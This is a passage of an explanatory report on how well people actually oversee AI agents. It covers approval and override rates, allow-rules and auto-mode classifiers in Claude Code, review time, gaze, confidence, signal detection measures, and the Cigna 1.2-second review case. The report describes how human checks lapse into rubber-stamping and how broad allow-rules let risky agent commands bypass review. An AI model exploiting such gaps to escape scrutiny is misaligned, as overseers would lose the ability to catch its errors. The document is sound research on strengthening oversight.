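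Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments. The study doesn't measure how many of its questions were necessary or how often it failed to ask when it should have.

### Less involvement in complex work

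On Anthropic's developer interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement. On the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws, 67% did.

This looks like misplaced attention, but Anthropic offers two less worrying explanations. One is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. The other is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom and intervene when needed.

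The first explanation gives a reason for the missing attention but doesn't show that the work could do without it. The second would be more reassuring, but Anthropic can't measure users' experience on that interface, so it rests on an analogy with Claude Code. A task's complexity is also a poor measure of how much it needs human judgment. Writing a compiler is hard and mostly harmless, while a one-line edit can take down a website. Whether the 20-point gap is a problem depends on how much of the missing involvement concerned actions that needed a person.

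Both percentages are probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, for instance because a transcript contained a message that the agent was only analysing. The study also didn't capture any review that happened later, outside its data.

A second Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, but about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

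This is roughly the division of labour that people hope for, since planning involves more judgment calls. But execution can also involve high-stakes decisions, such as choosing the command that clears a database. Following the execution would also take a lot of reading. Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn in the study, which would take nearly ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The average was 3,200 words for users whom the classifier rated as experts. Few people probably read all of that before they send the next instruction.

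### Approvals, plans and allow-rules

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93%, though the difference may come from how Anthropic counted. A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people review carefully, since a perfect reviewer in the running example would approve 98% of actions. However, in a trial that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers, people also approved most of the dangerous commands.

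Users treat plans very differently from permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan sets out what Claude intends to do while changing course is still easy, and there is often more than one sensible way to proceed. A permission prompt typically shows a single command in the middle of a job. So people evidently do push back in Claude Code when they have a real choice to make. Someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another, though, so the 39% isn't an error rate. Anthropic also doesn't report how long people spent on plans or prompts, so the difference in rejections can't be used to measure a difference in attention.

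The 97% covers only the prompts that people saw. Many users had already written *allow-rules*, which let certain commands run without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, since a Python program can also delete files or send data. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Also, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

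Whether allow-rules help depends on how well they separate safe actions from dangerous ones. Suppose rules in the running example let 900 of the 1,000 actions through without a prompt, which leaves the reviewer 72 seconds for each of the other 100. If the rules cover only harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, all 20 bad actions are among the remaining 100, and the lift rises from 1 to 10. If the rules are so broad that they let bad actions through at the same rate as good ones, 18 of the 20 never reach the reviewer, so recall falls to 10% and the lift stays at 1. Most of the rules Anthropic counted are of the broad kind.

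Anthropic published these figures to support a product decision. From August 14 it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action in place of the user, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic therefore had a reason to emphasise how little people scrutinise prompts, although the allow-rule counts come straight from users' settings and are less open to interpretation. Approval rates from before and after the change also describe different sets of actions.

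### Six agent hours for every human hour

The October 2026 report by Wilmers and colleagues on Anthropic's staff is the fullest account of one workplace. Agents' working hours overtook employees' in March and were six times as high by August. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

The 6 to 1 ratio depends on how the researchers counted hours. They included only sessions that employees had started themselves, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They added together the hours of subagents, the helpers that an agent launches to work in parallel, so one request that keeps ten helpers busy for an hour counts as ten hours. For people, they multiplied the number of employees by 40 hours a week. The ratio therefore indicates how much work there is to oversee, but doesn't measure how much of it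 anyone oversees. Nor does it mean that each employee watches six agents at a time.

The report also estimates how long people would need to read everything their agents write, assuming 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a software engineer's commentary, sets out the weekly figures for four groups:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
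|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

As Hochstein points out, a week has only 168 hours. An engineer who spent 40 of them reading would get through about 9% of the output, and probably less, because 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose and much of the output is presumably code. Engineers don't need to read all of it, just as nobody needs to study all 1,000 actions in the example, but they do have to choose what to read, and the report doesn't measure how well they choose.

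The agents don't make the choice easier. One engineer quoted in the report complained that their escalations carry no usable ranking. The engineer compared the agents to children who each announce, "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency", in the same tone as the child with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this complaint with older research on automation, which held that a machine needs some model of what the people around it are doing before it can judge when to interrupt them.

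Employees have responded with what the report calls **meta-work**, which is managing agents instead of working on the task itself. It includes writing instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Some employees have one agent triage other agents' requests. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions, and infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. These are shares of sessions, not of working hours, and they come from a classifier applied to one-line summaries of 2,000 sampled chats. They also combine reviewing an agent's work, which is oversight, with building a dashboard, which prepares for oversight but may not lead anyone to look at the right case. A measure of attention should count the two separately.

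Some of people's attention may not appear in agent logs. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports for Fortune that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of that increase comes from the company's growth, but technical staff who manage nobody also spent 16% more time in meetings. If people use that time to decide what the agents should do, they are making some of the most important judgment calls outside any agent session, and a lift calculated from session logs would miss them.

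### When an agent is waiting

Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in employees' interactive sessions waiting for a person. This is the report's most striking evidence that human attention is the bottleneck, but it supports that conclusion less strongly than it first appears to.

Hochstein notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle employee still draws a salary, but an idle session costs very little, so a sensible person might open more sessions than they can attend to and go to whichever is most useful next. Olsen and Wood deliberately gave users too many robots in order to count how many a person could keep going, so idle robots in their experiment weren't a sign of failure. By that method, an employee with ten open sessions, each active 20% of the time, has a fan-out of about 2.

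Agents can also spend most of their time waiting even when they aren't waiting for a person. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed one night in which agents built 11 features for a phone app while another AI session approved the plans and merged the results. The model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest of the time included test runs, builds and idle time between messages. After a few changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features.

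This log covers only one developer. Its 74% is not comparable with Anthropic's 80%, because Wilmers and colleagues count the time an agent spends running tools as work. The log does show that low utilisation can have causes that more human attention wouldn't fix, so a log has to record what each agent was waiting for.

Even when an agent is waiting for a person, it may not need attention. One agent may have stopped halfway through repairing a customer's account because it needs a decision, and each hour of delay does some harm. Another may have finished its job at noon in a window that nobody has closed. Both waits count toward the 80%, but only the first agent needed someone's attention and didn't get it.

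## Do review time, gaze or confidence show that a person is really thinking?

A log can show that a case was open on someone's screen for three minutes, but not whether the person was reading it, answering a message or looking out of the window. To find out whether people were thinking, researchers have used other signals, such as how sure people feel, what they click on, where they look and how fast their hearts beat. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded all of these at once while people worked with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes.

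### An agent that made silent mistakes

The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each had six short programming tasks. In every task the agent wrote a single function, such as one that calculates how much each member owes. Its code was correct in two of the tasks, visibly broken in two and silently wrong in two. Participants' work had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it. The visibly broken code failed these checks, with a comment that pointed out the problem, while the silently wrong code passed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

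In the billing task, for example, the silently wrong code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The study distinguishes three kinds of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Participants rated their confidence and their thoroughness from 1 to 5.
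- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did to check, such as inspecting the code, rereading the requirements, running tests or questioning the agent.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found the defect and fixed it.

Employers care most about effective oversight but can rarely observe it directly, so it matters how well the other two predict it. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result.

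### Confidence and thoroughness

Participants were almost as confident when they failed to fix the defect as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average rating was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they succeeded. A rule requiring a second review whenever confidence was 3 or lower would have applied to only 9 of the 43 flawed solutions. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, but their average confidence on silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

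Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found much the same in a simpler task. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion (a line of code stating what should be true of the function's result). The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have achieved by guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Some assertions came with an explanation in plain English. Poor explanations lowered accuracy compared with good ones, and raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 compared with no explanation. This is worrying for approval requests, which often include the agent's account of what it is about to do.

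The thoroughness ratings in the agent study were more informative. They averaged 4.14 when participants caught the silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, since people who generally gave high ratings had not necessarily checked more than people who gave low ones. Of the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten gave a higher rating to the task where they caught it, and only one gave that task a lower rating.

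However, participants gave these ratings after the task, when those who had just found and fixed a bug had good reason to call themselves thorough. Reviewers would also have a motive to inflate their ratings if their employer used the ratings to judge performance.

### Looking busy

Participants nearly always did something that looked like checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

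| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some check beyond the mandatory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28.)

The biggest drop is between the second and third rows. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. These checks would appear as review in an activity log. In another five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

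Participants made some extra check in about 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round of three tasks and 91% in the second, while the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. A count of checks would have missed this improvement. The researchers found that people targeted their checks better in the second round and interpreted the results better. This may partly be an effect of the experiment, because participants had just seen their first-round results. One began to suspect "a trap in the questions", which an employee would have less reason to do.

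A more useful measure would count only checks that address something likely to go wrong in the particular case, but identifying those checks takes a lot of work. The researchers coded participants' messages and tests by hand, and two coders agreed on 75% of the sample they both examined.

### Does more time lead to more catches?

Time on task was one of the strongest signals. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The association held in a statistical model that accounted for the round, the task's position in the session and repeated observations of the same person.

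Participants who caught the defect spent some of the extra five minutes working out its cause, getting the code changed and running the checks again. Their longer total time therefore doesn't show that slower reviewers catch more. Time up to the moment of noticing the defect would be a fairer comparison.

The differences between tasks also count against a simple link between review time and catching defects. One task was to merge overlapping class times, and the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Participants averaged 8.67 minutes on this task, and 1 of 12 caught the defect. They averaged 6.14 minutes on the billing task, and 9 of 12 caught the missing refunds. Across all six tasks, average time and catch rate have a weak negative correlation of about −0.4, though with so few tasks this could easily be chance.

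Skill or suspicion might also affect both how long people review and how many defects they fix. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Someone who suspects a particular problem will probably stay longer and look in a better place. Participants decided for themselves when they were done, so researchers would have to give randomly chosen reviewers more time to separate these explanations. Extra time probably helps a reviewer who knows what to look for much more than one who keeps rerunning the same example.

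The pattern could even reverse for approval requests. A reviewer who sees a command that would delete the customer database can reject it immediately and has nothing to repair, so some of the best catches may come from the shortest reviews.

Participants also seemed to fix more silent defects right after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 (50%) that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The researchers call the result suggestive because the second group contained only six people, and two more catches would have tripled its rate. If it holds up, attention may fade after even one good result, and a test run just after an incident will make reviewers look more alert than usual.

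### Pauses, eye movements and heart rate

When participants fixed a silent defect, they had spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. Typing speed and cursor movement made no difference. People presumably stop typing to read and think, but in an office they also stop to take phone calls, so a pause doesn't prove that someone is thinking. Still, software that treats a pause in typing as idleness might give the most careful reviewers the worst scores.

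Eye-tracking data from participants' smart glasses gave little indication of whether a given person was about to catch a defect. Participants made 147 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect and 167 in tasks where they did not. But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other made about 7 more fixations per minute when they caught it, so the overall difference seems to come from which people caught defects. Heart and breathing data from a smartwatch did not reliably separate catches from misses either, and mainly showed people becoming calmer during the session.

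Gaze can still be a useful check on what people report about themselves. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by as much as 60% for one 25-line passage, and many said they had reviewed it more thoroughly. The researchers measured thoroughness by the length of saccades, the jumps between fixations, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading. Participants' saccades were about as long as before.

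That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. Someone who reads a function twice with equal care has arguably reviewed it more thoroughly, but their eyes make jumps of the same length both times. The researchers had put faults in the code but did not score whether participants found them, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped.

### Comparing gaze with an ideal

Gaze has been more useful in aviation, where psychologists have a standard to compare it with. Christopher Wickens's **SEEV model** predicts how people divide their gaze between different areas, such as the instruments in a cockpit, from four factors:

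- *Salience* is how strongly an area catches the eye, as a flashing light does.
- *Effort* is the work of moving attention there.
- *Expectancy* is how likely the area is to offer new information.
- *Value* is how much that information matters to the task.

Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe how the model guides the simulated operator in a NASA program for studying how people work with complex machines. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2016) explains that the model can also help designers narrow down possible display layouts.

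An ideal observer would allocate attention by expectancy and value alone, since a light doesn't become important because it flashes. Suppose a driver's view of the road changes four times as often as the navigation screen, and each change matters three times as much. The road should then get 12 times as much attention as the screen, or about 92% of the driver's gaze. If an eye tracker shows that the road gets only 75%, the driver is looking at the screen too much, perhaps because it is bright. This calculation is similar to the one for lift, but it applies to one person's field of view.

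Wickens and Sebok report a strong correlation (0.85) between the model's predictions and how pilots divided their gaze in a realistic simulation of an automated 747 cockpit. But people can look in roughly the right places and still miss a change, so Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested an extended version that predicts whether people notice one. They compared its predictions with 25 studies of pilots' responses to unexpected safety-critical events.

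An ideal gaze pattern is much harder to define for text or code than for a cockpit. An altimeter stays in one place and always shows altitude, so researchers can work out in advance how often a pilot should look at it. Every contract or code change is different, and the value of looking at a line depends on whether something is wrong with it, which is what the reviewer is trying to find out. In the class-times task, the whole defect was one wrong comparison, and a reviewer could look straight at it for several seconds while thinking about something else. There may also be no line to look at, because the problem is an omission, such as a requirement that the code never deals with.

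Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. But to measure this, researchers had to know where the bugs were, which usually means planting them.

Gaze records may be more useful for showing what a reviewer skipped. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looked at and for how long. If a developer's eyes never reached the last 40 lines of a file, they didn't review them. The tool would have to be accurate enough to support that conclusion, and staff would have to accept a camera on them while they work.

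### Review time as a floor test

Review time can be used in the same way, without a camera. If someone approves a case faster than anyone could read it, they can't have read it.

An organisation sets the floor by estimating how many words a reviewer must read to make the decision and dividing by a fast reading speed. Suppose approving a payment means comparing a 200-word invoice with a 100-word order. At 500 words a minute, twice the ordinary pace, reading both takes 36 seconds. The reviewer in the running example averages 7.2 seconds per action, enough to read only 60 words at that speed, so most of the approvals would fall below the floor. The share that do is a minimum estimate of routine approval.

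Passing the test shows very little. The participants who missed silent defects spent an average of 5.8 minutes per task, long enough to pass almost any minimum. A reviewer may also fail because they read the case earlier or watched the agent prepare it, so timing should start when the material first appears on their screen, which may be well before the approval request. Reviewers who know about the minimum can wait before they click, so the test probably works better as an occasional audit than as a target.

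### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known case of very short reviews predates today's AI agents. In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, a doctor signed off the denial, often in a batch, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 took 10 seconds.

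Denying 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. The number of denials alone also suggests that reviews were very short. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if the doctor did nothing else for 40 hours a week, that would leave about 10 seconds per claim, hardly enough to open and read a patient's file.

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors. A Cigna fact sheet says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that it matches codes without algorithms or AI. It also says that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match, but doesn't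 say how long the reviews take.

If the decision is just a matter of matching codes, looking at them for longer would add little, but the doctor's signature would add no medical judgment either. The patient's file can also matter. ProPublica describes a man whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. An independent doctor later read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The short review times are strong evidence that doctors weren't reading such files, but we can't tell from them how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

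Cigna already had much of the data for a floor test. It sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. Measuring speed this way can make careful work look bad. In an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, a doctor who reviewed other kinds of claims at Cigna said she studied guidelines and medical records before each decision. She cleared fewer cases than many of her peers.

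Patients sued in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead. The judge wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even provide oversight of the algorithm. A court must assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the judge did not find that the reviews were that short. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) quotes the judge's rejection of Cigna's argument that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also found that three of the six named plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx and dismissed their claims about it.

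In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about 1.2-second reviews and denied that PxDx is an algorithm. According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), by August 2026 they had exchanged most of their documents, were still questioning witnesses, and had a trial date of 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

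## What do approval and override rates reveal?

The approval rate is the share of an AI system's proposals that people accept, and the override rate is the share that they reject or change. Any system that asks for approval can record both with little extra work, so organisations are most likely to have these numbers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists the rejection rate among the evidence that human approval of an agent is more than a formality. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also recommends checking rejection and correction rates, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

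Suppose the reviewer in the running example rejects 30 of the 1,000 daily actions. The approval rate is then 97%, the same as for permission prompts in Claude Code. If the reviewer is careful and the 30 rejections include 18 of the 20 bad actions, only two bad actions go ahead. If the reviewer chooses the 30 at random, the rejections include 0.6 bad actions on average, so about 19 bad actions go ahead and about 29 good ones are blocked.

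Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculated how accurate final decisions could be at a given approval rate. If an AI system is right in 70% of yes-or-no decisions and a person accepts 70% of its recommendations, anywhere from 40% to 100% of the final decisions could be correct. In the running example, the range is 95% to 99%. It is narrower only because bad actions are rare, and it still extends from catching none of the 20 bad actions to catching all of them. The agent would be right 98% of the time without a reviewer, so a 97% approval rate doesn't show whether the reviewer prevents more mistakes than they cause.

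### Separating skill from strictness

**Signal detection theory**, which models decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone was present or a medical scan shows disease, can help tell the two reviewers apart. Applied to review, it assumes that each action looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Bad actions look more suspicious on average, but some look innocent, and some good actions look suspicious. The reviewer rejects actions that look more suspicious than a certain cut-off, called their *criterion*.

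The theory needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad actions that the reviewer rejects, which is the same as the catch rate. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good actions that the reviewer rejects. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), measures skill by how far apart good and bad actions appear to the reviewer. The second, c, measures strictness. It is zero when the reviewer's cut-off lies midway between the two groups, positive when they are reluctant to reject, and negative when they reject readily.

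The careful reviewer has a hit rate of 18/20, or 0.90, and a false-alarm rate of 12/980, or 0.012. That makes d′ = 1.28 + 2.25, or about 3.5. The random reviewer rejects 3% of the bad actions and 3% of the good ones, so d′ is 0. The approval rate can also differ between reviewers with exactly the same skill:

| Reviewer | Bad actions rejected | Good actions rejected | Approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
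| Careful | 18 | 12 | 97% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Random (on average) | 0.6 | 29.4 | 97% | 0 | 1.9 |
| As skilled as the careful one, quicker to reject | 19 | 38 | 94% | 3.5 | 0 |
| As skilled as the careful one, slower to reject | 16 | 3 | 98% | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Simple accuracy depends on both skill and strictness. Wixted imagines two people taking a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. The first person is 84% accurate and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. Their accuracy differs because the second person says yes more readily.

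How strict a reviewer should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. With 49 good actions for every bad one, a neutral criterion is best only if letting a bad action through costs 49 times as much as blocking a good one. If a bad action costs $5,000, as in the earlier example, a needless rejection would have to cost about $100. If a needless rejection costs less than that, the reviewer should reject more readily. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that scoring only hits favors reviewers who reject too much, since anyone can get a perfect hit rate by rejecting everything.

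These measures need much more data than an approval rate. Like escalation recall, H depends on the bad actions that nobody stopped, and bad actions are rare. The random reviewer would catch none of the 20 on more than half of days, and z(0) is infinite. Statisticians usually handle this by adding half a case to each count, but the result still varies a lot from day to day. On about one day in eight, the random reviewer would catch two or more bad actions by luck and score a d′ of about 0.7 or higher. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies equally among good and bad actions, but Wixted says real data often contradict this.

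### Applying the theory to oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to study people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that researchers should study separately what affects people's ability to detect errors and what affects their tendency to report them. For example, a clearer display might help reviewers detect errors, while a manager who complains about delays might only make them more reluctant to report the errors they detect.

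Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring tool applies the same cut-off to everyone, the cut-off excludes more women than men, and the tool turns down a woman who scored just below it. A reviewer who objects would score a hit if the standard is equal pass rates for men and women, and a false alarm if the standard is the same cut-off for everyone. The reviewer's d′ therefore depends partly on someone else's choice of standard. The problem is worse with judgment calls, because a rejection can't be scored as either a hit or a false alarm.

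*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that the criterion can shift without a significant change in accuracy. In the experiment, 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone, depending on the version. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change the criterion. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion shifted just as much.

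Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". It isn't obviously harmful, because people working alone were so strict (a criterion of about 1.2) that they missed many real themes, and the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. The same shift would be more worrying in a forensic case, where saying yes means accusing someone. The experiment provides only indirect evidence about reviewers, because it scored whether people found the themes, not whether they caught the AI's mistakes.

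### Recording the person's own answer first

Neither an approval nor a hit rate shows what the person would have done without the AI. Someone who accepts a correct recommendation may have been persuaded by it, or may have had the same answer in mind already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer once on their own, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. They calculate two ratios:

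- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew whether to trust the AI's advice or their own answer would score 1 on each. Calculating them requires the person's first answer, the AI's advice, the person's final answer and the correct answer for each case.

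A simpler measure, the *switch fraction*, needs only the first three. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 40 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 30 of them, and the person switches 20 times. The switch fraction is 50%. If all 20 switches were to right answers, RAIR is 67% and RSR is 100%. If only 10 were, RAIR is 33% and RSR is 0%, because the person gave up all 10 of their own right answers.

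Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI system was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Without explanations, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. When the system highlighted the words behind its advice, RAIR rose to 39%, an increase that was only just statistically significant, while RSR stayed about the same at 69%.

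People kept their own answer in 72% of cases when the AI was wrong, but a RAIR of 30% means that they also kept it in 70% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong. They apparently stuck to their first answer about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. This casts doubt on Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With the highlighted words, people kept their answer in 69% of cases when the advice was wrong and 61% when it was right, which suggests a little more discernment.

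Other experiments show why both ratios are necessary. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features mattered, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made advice more persuasive whether or not it was right. An overall score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the gain didn't come from catching more errors, since people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

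The two ratios leave out every case where the person and the AI gave the same first answer, including those where both were wrong. A reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI could therefore score well and still miss many errors. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions have no separate human answer, and that people may stick to a first answer because they have committed to it. When an agent does the work, getting a separate human answer can also mean doing the job twice. A benefits officer could decide a sample of claims before seeing the AI's decisions, but a programmer can't reasonably write each 400-line change before reviewing the agent's version.

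### Comparing overrides with the machine's error rate

If an organisation knows how often its AI system is wrong, it can use the override rate to work out the minimum number of mistakes a reviewer made, even without knowing which cases were wrong. In the running example, the system makes 20 errors a day, so a perfect reviewer would override it 20 times. A reviewer who rejects 5 actions must have let at least 15 bad ones through, and a reviewer who rejects 30 must have blocked at least 10 good ones.

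Schoeffer and colleagues' results also imply that a reviewer who rejects more than 40 actions, twice the number of bad ones, will make more mistakes than the agent would alone. Even if the reviewer catches all 20 bad actions, more than 20 of the rejections will be needless. This comparison gives equal weight to approving a bad action and rejecting a good one. If approving a bad action does far more harm, rejecting 60 actions to catch all 20 bad ones may be well worth it.

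The check can expose a bad reviewer, but a reviewer can also pass it while missing most bad actions. If there are 20 bad actions a day on average, someone who rejects 20 actions at random matches the error rate but catches only 0.4 bad actions on average. The number of bad actions also varies by chance, from about 11 to 29 on most days, so a single day's mismatch means little. The error rate must be measured independently of the reviewer's own rejections, or the comparison is circular. It should also be recent, because an error rate measured before a software update may no longer apply.

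### When a screening tool showed the wrong scores

The best field evidence that people can override the right cases comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children involved. Staff used the score, the call and the county's records to decide whether to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

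The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, often by reading them as zero. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. They analysed 11,802 referrals, leaving out cases where staff had no discretion.

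Staff investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the tool arrived, but they chose different ones, so they had not simply ignored it. Of the cases whose corrected scores qualified them for the mandatory label, staff investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% after.

Staff also overrode the tool, declining to investigate 34% of all cases with a mandatory label and 43% of those that had the label by mistake. They were better at correcting for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate a case that deserved the mandatory label as one that had it. There was little sign that they corrected for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

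The outcomes of the investigations support the staff's choices. Among investigated families in the same 11-to-15 range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

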